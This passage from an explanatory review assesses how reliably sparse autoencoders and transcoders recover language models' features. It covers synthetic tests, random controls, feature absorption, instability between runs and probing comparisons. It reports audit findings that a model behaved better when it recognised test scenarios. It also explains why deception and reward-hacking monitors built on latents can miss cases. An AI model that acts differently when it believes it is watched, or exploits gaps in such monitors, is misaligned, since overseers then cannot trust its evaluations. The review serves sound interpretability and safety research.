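The result was similar with other sparsity rules and other values of k. These are averages over three training runs, where the error is a share of the output's total size:

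| Sparsity rule | SAE error | Transcoder error | SAE similarity | Transcoder similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

This should have been an easy case for the autoencoder. Its method assumes that each activation is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, with no negative strengths, which is exactly true here. Its dictionary was the right size, so it could have learned the true vectors. It was also given the output it had to rebuild, while the transcoder had to predict which units the input would activate.

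The autoencoder still found directions other than the model's own units, and these rebuilt the output with an error of about 4 percent. A small error is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the model's units, even when the model does compute with sparse units. In an ordinary dense model, nobody knows whether the autoencoder's assumptions hold.

Korznikov and colleagues think the transcoder did better because it had to reproduce what the layer does with its input, which rules out many convenient but wrong solutions. The match in form between a TopK transcoder and a layer of the Sparse Transformer doesn't seem to fully explain the advantage. With k = 4 or 16, or with BatchTopK or Matryoshka, the form no longer matches, but the transcoder's similarity was still at least 1.5 times the autoencoder's.

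The test covers one layer of a very small model. The average also counts every unit equally, including those that are rarely or never active, and the synthetic results suggest that rare features are the hardest to find. The units that matter most for predictions may therefore have been recovered better than average.

### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

The same layer can be used to watch polysemantic units form. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 units only to match the outputs of the 8,192-unit sparse layer, with no separate language task. The error fell to about 8 percent.

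They then recorded how active each dense unit was, on average, when a given sparse unit was active. About 20 dense units accounted for 80 percent of the activity associated with a typical sparse unit, while about 150 sparse units accounted for 80 percent of a dense unit's associations. These figures are consistent because there are eight times as many sparse units as dense ones, and 8 × 20 is 160.

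One dense unit shows what such a mixture looks like. Its four strongest associations were with sparse units that:

- respond to "own" and promote words for parts of the body
- respond to "they" and promote verbs
- respond to "together" and promote "again" or "in"
- respond to "upon" and promote expressions of time.

No short label covers all four. But the mixing wasn't random, because sparse units that were often active together tended to share dense units. A dense unit's weights also resembled a weighted average of its sparse units' weights. Their cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the team shuffled the associations.

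This supports the idea that dense units are hard to read because each one stores parts of many sparse features. It doesn't show that ordinary language models work this way, because this dense layer was imitating a computation that was already sparse. A useful test would be to train an autoencoder or transcoder on the dense layer and check whether it recovers the original 8,192 units, but the study doesn't report one.

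### Autoencoders with random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed one part at random. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on the model Gemma 2 2B and used three kinds of restricted autoencoder:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction, and training only adjusts when it is active and how strongly.
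- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training adjusts its threshold and its direction.

The best restricted autoencoder scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. If these tests measure learned features, ordinary autoencoders should have done much better than any restricted version.

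The probing test picks the single latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it separates them. The editing test replaces some of one word's latent values with another word's. For example, it might use values from "Tokyo" to change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping French as its answer for the language Parisians speak. The test's score is the average of the success rates for changing the intended fact and for leaving other facts unchanged.

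The headline figures are less damaging than they look, because they take the best restricted version for each test. The full results for BatchTopK with an average of 160 active latents are more mixed:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

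The editing result comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which can still learn a good deal. A latent with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. But requiring a similarity of at least 0.95 to the start, which caps similarity to such a feature at about 0.31, lowered the editing score only slightly, to 0.68.

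With a fully frozen decoder, the editing score dropped to 0.55, close to the roughly 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get. Such an edit never changes the intended fact but always leaves the others alone. One restricted autoencoder on Llama 3 8B confirms this. It explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, but it still scored 0.49 on editing. Little can be learned from the editing test on that model, because even the ordinary autoencoder scored only 0.53.

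The interpretability result depends on which part of the autoencoder is random. A label describes when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both kinds of frozen decoder are paired with a trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is a better control. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7, far fewer than one would expect from an ordinary autoencoder with an average score of 0.90. Random weights still produced some readable latents, since among tens of thousands, some will line up with a group of related texts by chance.

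In all 30 comparisons across two models, the ordinary autoencoders explained significantly more of the variance. They were significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20, so the differences are usually real but often small. TopK's success with synthetic features didn't carry over to real activations, where its restricted versions also came close to the ordinary one. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and state that they are not rejecting the method.

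### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Another check is to train autoencoders as usual, but on a randomized language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had the weights from before any training. In others, the team replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either throughout the model or everywhere except the token embeddings. They trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 on each version and ran a fuzzing test on 100 latents from each autoencoder.

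In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control scored much worse, near chance. It kept the trained weights but replaced every token with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

The control suggests where the readable latents come from. Text already has a sparse structure, because any given word is absent from most passages. If the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D contains their directions, multiplying by random weights W gives

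Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change but the sparse list z stays the same, so an autoencoder can still find z. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in small examples that random networks make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

A latent from an untrained model can have an accurate label, such as "the word 'short'", that doesn't describe anything the model has learned. The label may even be faithful in a limited sense, because the random network does pass on which word it received.

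Heap and colleagues did find a difference between random and trained models in how many different tokens activated each latent. Latents in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in trained models responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. The fuzzing score didn't reflect this difference because a latent for one word is at least as easy to describe as one for an abstract idea.

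The overlap also doesn't appear in every model. In the smallest Pythia models, latents from random versions scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues found a clear gap between the trained and random versions of their one-layer transformer. In models trained on chess games, autoencoders extracted much more of the game's structure from trained weights than from random ones.

### Too little structure, or tests that are too easy?

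These results have two possible explanations. Autoencoders may learn little about the model and mostly reflect the text or the large number of latents. Or they may learn something about the model, but the usual tests are so easy that a random version can pass them too.

Harder tests support the second reading. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on how a model identifies the recipient in sentences about giving. They tried to control the model's answer by changing a few latents. Autoencoders with frozen random decoders did markedly worse at this than trained ones. The review also reports a large gap between trained and random models in chess, where a program can check whether a latent tracks a piece's position.

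*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a similar gap in matching corresponding terms, for example between biomedical vocabularies. The method compares the terms' active latents and gives rare latents more weight. A random encoder with the same number of latents (131,072) and the same weighting did worse than the model's plain dense activations on every test. On the biomedical tests, the trained autoencoder scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random one on a measure that is 1 when the right match always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. The comparison wasn't quite even, because 11 percent of the random latents were never active in the sample used to set the thresholds, but the gap is consistent enough to show that the trained latents are better than random ones.

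An autoencoder can learn something about a model without finding the features the model uses. In the Sparse Transformer, the autoencoder's latents were much closer to the true units than random directions were, but still far from matching them. This can happen in several known ways.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide a feature among several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase l and another for tokens that begin with a capital L. Splitting isn't necessarily a problem for a reader, because both latents have clear labels. But we can't use the number of latents to count the model's features, and a person who finds only the lowercase latent will miss the tokens that begin with a capital L.

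Absorption is harder to notice. The same team found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It was active for most of them but not for "short", although the model could spell that word. A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

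The researchers set the "short" latent to zero to check whether the model used this information. This reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. After they took the "starts with S" part out of the latent's direction, removing the latent had little effect. The model was using a "starts with S" feature that the "starts with S" latent did not capture.

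The sparsity constraint itself causes absorption. Suppose a general feature is present in 25 percent of inputs, and a specific one is present in 5 percent, always together with the general one. If each feature has its own latent, an average of 0.30 latents are active per input. If the specific latent also includes the general feature's direction, the general latent can stay inactive when both features are present. The average falls to 0.25, and the reconstruction is just as good. Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the absorbing solution. When the same features occurred independently, it learned them correctly.

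They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes its place.

Hierarchies like this are common in language. Every dog is an animal, for example, and every instance of "short" is a word that starts with S. So a latent can be inactive even when the feature in its label is present. This matters most when someone wants to use the latent to detect something like deception, because the exceptions can look arbitrary, and reading the passages that activate the latent most won't reveal them.

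### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that k has a right value, and that setting it lower makes the latents themselves wrong. Researchers usually treat k as a trade-off instead, where a lower k gives a simpler code but a larger error.

Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. Ten percent of inputs contain only A, ten percent contain only B, ten percent contain both, and the rest contain neither. With k = 1, a correct dictionary, in which each latent points along one feature, leaves out a feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.10. If each latent tilts 22.5 degrees towards the other feature, it fits single features slightly worse but the pair much better, and the error falls to about 0.06. Training to minimize this error therefore favors the tilted latents, although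 neither represents a single feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were present on average. The autoencoder learned every feature when its target was 11 active latents, but when the target was 5, all its latents were mixtures of features. At the lower target, its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing the true features at the same sparsity, so choosing the dictionary with the lower error would mean rejecting the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that whenever the target is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training that starts there moves away from it.

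The mixing follows the correlations between features. A latent includes a positive amount of features that tend to occur with its own feature and a negative amount of features that tend not to. In the paper's example, the latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. Too high a target also causes mixing, but in the experiment with 50 features, many latents remained correct when the target was 18.

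In real models, nobody knows the right number of active latents. The two researchers propose estimating it by comparing the directions of all pairs of latents, since latents that contain parts of the same features will resemble each other. In the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest at the true number. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and probing also worked best near 200. Many published autoencoders have fewer than 100 active latents. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used 32 when they compared autoencoders and skip transcoders on the same two models, though for feedforward layers, where the best number could be different.

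Their measure is better for ruling out low numbers of active latents than for finding the best number. In one layer of Gemma, the measure hardly changed over a wide range. At 750 active latents, some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough, so there may be no single number that suits them all.

### Different latents from different runs

If an autoencoder finds the model's own features, training it again from a different random start should give the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on several models. For a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 latents shared only 30 percent of their features. TopK autoencoders varied more between runs than those with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

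Both runs could still be right if the model has far more than 131,000 features and each run finds a different selection, but then neither dictionary would be complete. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a full and universal list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each latent, they estimated how likely a similar one was to appear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording. A low overlap between runs can therefore exaggerate their disagreement, because it gives unimportant latents the same weight as important ones.

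They also found that the unstable latents differed individually between runs but lay within the same low-dimensional parts of the activation space. This resembles the rotation problem for linear codes, in which two sets of axes describe the same plane equally well. The information is then in the same place across runs, but each run divides it differently into single latents, which are what a person reads.

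*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that different runs can learn similar directions and still activate different latents for the same input. The paper calls consistency in directions and activations a "bare minimum" for uses such as oversight. But consistency doesn't prove that a latent is correct. Absorption makes the code sparser in every run, so several runs could agree on the same misleading latent.

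### When a successful edit misleads

Changing a latent and watching the output seems to be the most direct way to find out whether the model uses it. One complication is that the autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect. If a researcher changes a latent and gives the model the new reconstruction, the output may change because of the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation h:

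h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where z and z′ are the latent activations before and after the edit, and D contains the latent directions. If the edit changes nothing, the model receives exactly its original activation.

Even a clean edit can change a model's answer without revealing how the model produced the original one. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the edited direction combined a part that correlated with the concept but had no effect on the output and a part that could affect the output but was normally inactive. Copying the value along this direction from one input to another carried the signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use.

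A model may use a latent's feature and still give the same answer without it, because other parts of the model support the same prediction. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the feature is unused. For example, removing the three units in the Sparse Transformer's circuit for "mirror" left most of the word's probability intact. Edits are more convincing with controls, such as changes of the same size in other latents and values that occur in real text.

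### Proposed repairs

Several proposed solutions address one of these failures and have some supporting evidence. Transcoders have the strongest support so far, because they came much closer to the Sparse Transformer's true units under all five sparsity settings. But a similarity of 0.709 is still well short of recovering those units, and nobody has a comparable known set of true units for a large model.

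Lamsiyah and colleagues describe Group Bias Adaptation, which addresses varying feature frequencies by setting targets for how often different groups of latents should be active. In a synthetic test with 128 features, it recovered all of them when the targets covered the true range of frequencies, but only 3.9 percent when they didn't. In the same test, TopK recovered 98.4 percent with k = 20 and 23.4 percent with k = 50. Both methods can work very well on synthetic data, but they need information about the features that researchers don't have for a language model.

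To reduce the variation between runs, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the distinct latents from several runs into one autoencoder, which was more stable and explained as much of the variance as before. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an autoencoder trained on their artificial data still learned the correct features if k started too high and was lowered during training. It did not if k started too low, because it couldn't fully undo the mixtures it had already learned.

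Absorption has no established solution. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary wasn't enough to fix it, and they suggest methods that represent hierarchies explicitly. The nested dictionaries of Matryoshka autoencoders are a step in that direction, but they had the lowest similarity to the true units in the Sparse Transformer test. On synthetic data, they gained some moderately common features but lost some of the most common ones.

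Improving the controls is easier than improving the autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of autoencoder train the three restricted versions alongside it on the same data, repeat the runs from several random starts, and report the gap on each test separately. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points to Song and colleagues' measure of how consistently features reappear across runs, which could be reported alongside the usual scores.

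## Does the gain in readability hold up in large models?

The tests that compared latents with a model's own units used models with up to nine billion parameters. The leading laboratories' models probably represent many more features, so they need larger dictionaries.

### Dictionaries with millions of latents

In 2024, OpenAI trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that autoencoders with more latents generally did better on measures of feature quality. They recovered more of the features the researchers expected, simple explanations fitted their latents better, and each latent had a narrower effect on the model's output.

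But the dictionary also lost a lot of information. OpenAI reported that when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced GPT-4's original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

In the same year, Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. FeedBagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026), a short summary of the project, mentions latents that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, and others that relate to deception, bias and power-seeking. Anthropic also found that automated descriptions fitted randomly chosen latents significantly better than randomly chosen feedforward units, so the gain in readability did appear in a large commercial model.

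On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the latents were dead.

The main open releases since then have smaller dictionaries but cover many more layers and models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's dictionaries for five Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven models, including two mixtures of experts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds dictionaries for three smaller Qwen models and reports most of its tests on the smallest.

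| Models | Latents per dictionary | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 |

All these targets are below 200 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of mixed latents below that level in two much smaller models. The right number could be different in larger models, but they don't obviously need fewer active latents.

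Gemma Scope 2 includes several attempts to fix known problems. It uses nested dictionaries and penalizes latents that are active too often. For a few dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues also add a final phase of training with the loss

(MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β).

MSE is the mean squared error of the reconstruction. KL measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. β sets how much the predictions count, and α rescales KL to the size of MSE. With β = 0, training is the same as for an ordinary autoencoder. With a larger β, the dictionary has to preserve whatever affects the predictions, even if it is a small part of the activation.

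### What the latents leave out

An activation x is the sum of the dictionary's reconstruction and a remainder. The model computes with both, so a person who inspects only the latents misses the remainder.

The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can matter even when it is small. Suppose an activation contains one feature with a strength of 10 and another, at right angles to it, with a strength of 1. A dictionary that misses the second feature leaves 1/101 of the squared length unexplained, or about 1 percent. If the second feature determines whether the model answers "yes" or "no", someone inspecting the latents would miss what decided the answer.

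This is why researchers also measure how much the model's loss rises when it uses the reconstruction. This measure doesn't always agree with explained variance. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, He and colleagues found that raising the number of active latents from 80 to 160 hardly changed the explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions. Reconstructions of the residual stream and of feedforward outputs preserved performance better than reconstructions of attention outputs. For attention, a dictionary of 65,000 latents gave less stable results than one of 16,000.

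A few unusually large activations can also inflate explained variance. Suppose one token in 1,000 has an activation of length 100, and the other 999 have activations of length 1. The large activation has a squared length of 10,000, while the squared lengths of the others add up to 999. A dictionary that reconstructs the large activation perfectly but misses 30 percent of the squared length of the others has a total error of only 2.7 percent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore reports a total error and a separate "content" error for 44 published dictionaries.

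Developers deal with these outliers in different ways, which makes their error figures hard to compare. The Gemma Scope dictionaries exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Qwen-Scope* filters out extremely large activations, which are most common at the first token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the Qwen-Scope release doesn't specify the exact threshold.

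Some features are missing because they are too rare to get a latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic found latents for only about 60 percent of them in its largest dictionary. The lack of a latent for a borough therefore doesn't mean that the model didn't know it.

The same problem affects a search for a feature such as deception. If no deception latent is active, the feature may be absent, absorbed by another latent, or left in the remainder. Signs of rare but dangerous behaviour are especially likely to be missing.

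Even a good overall score doesn't guarantee that a particular latent works. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, point out that the score can be 0.99 when 5 percent of the latents behave incorrectly, if the others compensate. They studied pruning, in which developers remove some of a model's weights. A dictionary trained before pruning may describe the pruned model badly, and standard performance tests may not reveal this.

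A larger dictionary reduces the remainder, but it doesn't reliably make the latents more useful. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews evidence that reconstruction keeps improving with size while performance on other tasks often levels off or declines. It suggests that, with the extra latents, training rearranges information in ways that lower the error but are harder for people to read.

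### Detecting and steering known concepts

If a dictionary finds the right features, its latents should be good at detecting a concept in text or at making a model express it. The simplest alternatives use the dense activations directly. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The difference in means, which is simpler still, is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it.

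In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on more than 100 datasets. They chose conditions in which a sparse code might help, such as few examples, unbalanced groups, incorrect labels and new kinds of text. Probes on the sparse code's latents did better than ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement.

Comparisons between latents and dense activations depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an apparently contradictory study by Gallifant and colleagues, in which classifiers using latents from Gemma models did better than classifiers using the dense activation at the last token. The last token alone may miss information from earlier in the text, and the apparent advantage of latents shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the dense probe a learned weighted average over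 all the tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the choice of baseline can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies examined ways of combining tokens.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. When it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, ordinary probes worked better on new kinds of requests than probes on sparse autoencoder latents did. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, although Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

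Latents have also done poorly at steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its output. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025), tested steering and concept detection on two Gemma 2 models. Asking for the concept in the prompt controlled the output best, and the difference in means was among the best detection methods. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

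CLaS-Bench (2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language while staying on topic. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, on Llama 3.1 8B, a difference in means calculated from the dense activations scored 84.5, while one calculated from an autoencoder's latents scored 42.3. The dense method edited layer 20 and the sparse method layer 25. The methods also differed in which layers were available and how the researchers selected the settings. The dense procedure as a whole worked much better, but these other differences may account for part of the 42.2-point gap.

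There is a geometric reason to expect a dictionary latent to steer somewhat worse than the difference in means. The difference in means is computed from examples of the desired concept, while the dictionary learns its directions without any information about how they will be used. Suppose the closest latent is 45 degrees away from the best direction for steering. Moving the activation by one unit in the desired direction then also moves it by one unit in unrelated directions, which may make the answer less relevant or less fluent. A combination of several latents could come closer, but someone has to find it.

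The choice of latent also matters because a latent that responds to a concept in the input may have little effect on the output. Dana Arad and colleagues found in 2025 that steering worked two to three times as well after they removed latents with little effect on the relevant output. This made latents competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. AxBench's result therefore partly reflected how people chose latents, and choosing them well requires testing their effects as well as reading their labels.

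These tests weaken a common argument for sparse codes, that readable latents should also work better for monitoring and controlling a model. They don't measure readability directly, because a dense probe can detect a concept very accurately even if nobody could have guessed the concept from the probe's weights.

### Discovering concepts nobody named in advance

A probe requires someone to choose a concept and collect examples, while a dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Neuronpedia makes this distinction and adds that autoencoders find such concepts imperfectly. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also describes discovery without labels as autoencoders' clearest advantage.

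For example, in research published in June 2025, OpenAI investigated why models trained to give bad advice in one narrow area had started giving harmful answers in many others. The researchers compared latent activations before and after the extra training. One of the latents that stood out responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Increasing its activation made the original model give harmful answers, and decreasing it made the retrained model give fewer. The researchers could have tested this explanation with a probe, but they would have had to think of the explanation first.

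*Qwen-Scope* describes a simpler case, in which a Qwen model answered an English prompt but switched to Chinese partway through. The team ranked the latents by their activation on the faulty answer and found a strongly active one for Chinese. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text and kept the intended English answer. The label was obvious from the text, but the dictionary gave the team a specific direction to change without training a probe first.

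A dictionary can also be less complete when it is used for discovery than when it is used for detection. One that contains only 60 percent of the relevant features can still suggest a useful hypothesis, even though a monitor that missed 40 percent of cases would be a poor one. The researcher can then test the hypothesis by collecting examples and training a dense probe. However, the dictionary can't show that there is nothing else to find.

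### Small circuits of ordinary units

The case for dictionaries also depends on how hard a model's own units are to work with. Arora and colleagues found that these units are much better for tracing circuits than earlier comparisons had suggested.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They used four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the circuit and 40 others to test it. In the test, they replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average activation and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 feedforward units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made of autoencoder latents were no smaller.

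Earlier work had found much larger circuits, partly because many comparisons treated the outputs of a feedforward layer as its neurons. A feedforward layer in this model computes 14,336 unit activations and then converts them into 4,096 output numbers. A single active unit can change nearly all of these outputs, because it adds a list of 4,096 numbers to them. The outputs also have no privileged basis, for the reason given earlier for linear layers. When Arora and colleagues used the unit activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

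The other change concerned how to choose the units. Testing every unit separately would take too long, so researchers estimate its effect as

effect = change in activation × slope,

where the slope is how sensitive the model's answer is to the unit. The change is the difference between the unit's activation for "The parents" and for "The parent". The older method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several steps between the two. Arora and colleagues used ten steps. The average can be noisy in a deep network because the slope may change sharply along the way.

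Their replacement, RelP, calculates the slopes only once and treats each nonlinear step as linear for the sentence in question. Llama's units, for example, use the function x · σ(x), where σ(x) is between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28 the output is −0.28, but the curve is flat, so its ordinary slope is 0 and the input would get no credit for the output. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at its current value of 0.22. The slope is then 0.22, and multiplying it by −1.28 gives −0.28, the whole output.

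RelP also halves the slopes where the network multiplies two numbers, a and b. Otherwise, it would credit each number with the full product, for a total of 2ab. These approximations affect only which units the method selects, because the final test runs the original model.

Circuits of units have one clear advantage over circuits of latents. A dictionary's latents don't fully reconstruct the model's activations, and the tests let a circuit of latents include the remainder as one of its parts if it was important enough, so part of the circuit may have no readable label. Circuits of units have no such remainder because the model computes with the units themselves.

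### Why a small circuit need not be readable

A circuit can be small even if all of its units are polysemantic. In the earlier table of six units, unit 4 responds to Monday and trout. If the test sentences mention only days, unit 4 looks like a Monday unit and removing it has the expected effect, so the test would not reveal that it also responds to trout. The agreement test has the same limitation because it uses only four kinds of sentence.

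The compressed layer that Korznikov and colleagues built from the Sparse Transformer shows that this concern is realistic. Each sparse feature in that layer mainly involved about 20 polysemantic units. For a task that depended on ten such features, 200 units might therefore be enough, but none of them would have a simple label.

Arora and colleagues come closer to testing labels in a second experiment. They asked a version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their method selected 257 units. The researchers then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".

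Changing a group's activations usually had the effect its name implied. When the team suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Only changes to the "state" group left the top answer the same. Changing the activation of a single unit in layer 23 was enough to make the model name the state instead of the capital for most of 50 similar questions.

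These causal effects show that some ordinary units have useful labels. But the 23 units are less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Even so, some of the descriptions only partly fit their groups. One unit in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The second makes sense if the model uses several spelling clues to produce "Austin", but someone who read only the group's name would expect something narrower.

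Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. They suggest grouping the units automatically and improving their descriptions. The latents' circuits weren't smaller, which removes one reason for preferring latents. But this result doesn't change the large gap in label quality that Paulo and colleagues found in the same family of models.

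### What sparse features revealed in laboratory audits

Anthropic has used sparse features in several of its pre-release model audits. It publishes the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the model's internal representations changed during training. Features related to fake or suspicious content were among those that grew most on the test material, which suggested that the model was learning to recognize artificial test scenarios. When the researchers suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Some of its good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended on signs that it was being tested, which the researchers could not have learned from the behaviour alone.

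For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried sparse features as a practical tool alongside other methods. The next audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, went further. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, describes an autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers estimated which latents had the most effect on a given action, rather than relying only on which were active.

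*Section 4b* of the same summary describes a larger use, in which an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and checked latents related to deception, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Such a system can process far more text than people can read, but it can only flag features that have a working latent.

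*Qwen-Scope* describes using latents during training. The Qwen team added a penalty on certain language latents to reduce unwanted switching between languages. To reduce endless repetition, the team strengthened repetition latents so that the model would produce repetitive examples, then trained it to avoid them. Such failures are rare, so a model may otherwise produce too few examples to learn from.

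Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 mainly for other researchers. It says the tools should help them study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and cases where a model's stated reasoning doesn't match its internal state.

### Too many latents to read

Even when individual latents are readable, there can be too many activations to read in practice. If 100 latents are active for each token, a 1,000-token answer has 100,000 latent activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders valuable for studying safety-related behaviour but describes reading whole transcripts with them as "unwieldy". Many of the active latents represent grammar or particular words and have nothing to do with safety.

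In an experiment described in the same June update, Kevin Der and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole conversation turn before training the autoencoder, which reduces the 100,000 activations in the example to 100. In one test, a model had wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The strongest ordinary latents represented digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent from the averaged version represented wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what a person checking the transcript would want to know.

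The averaging also loses detail. A language model picked the right turn from ten candidates 95 percent of the time with ordinary latents and 74 percent of the time with averaged ones. But when asked which set described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged latents 77 percent of the time. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

### Descriptions in place of latents

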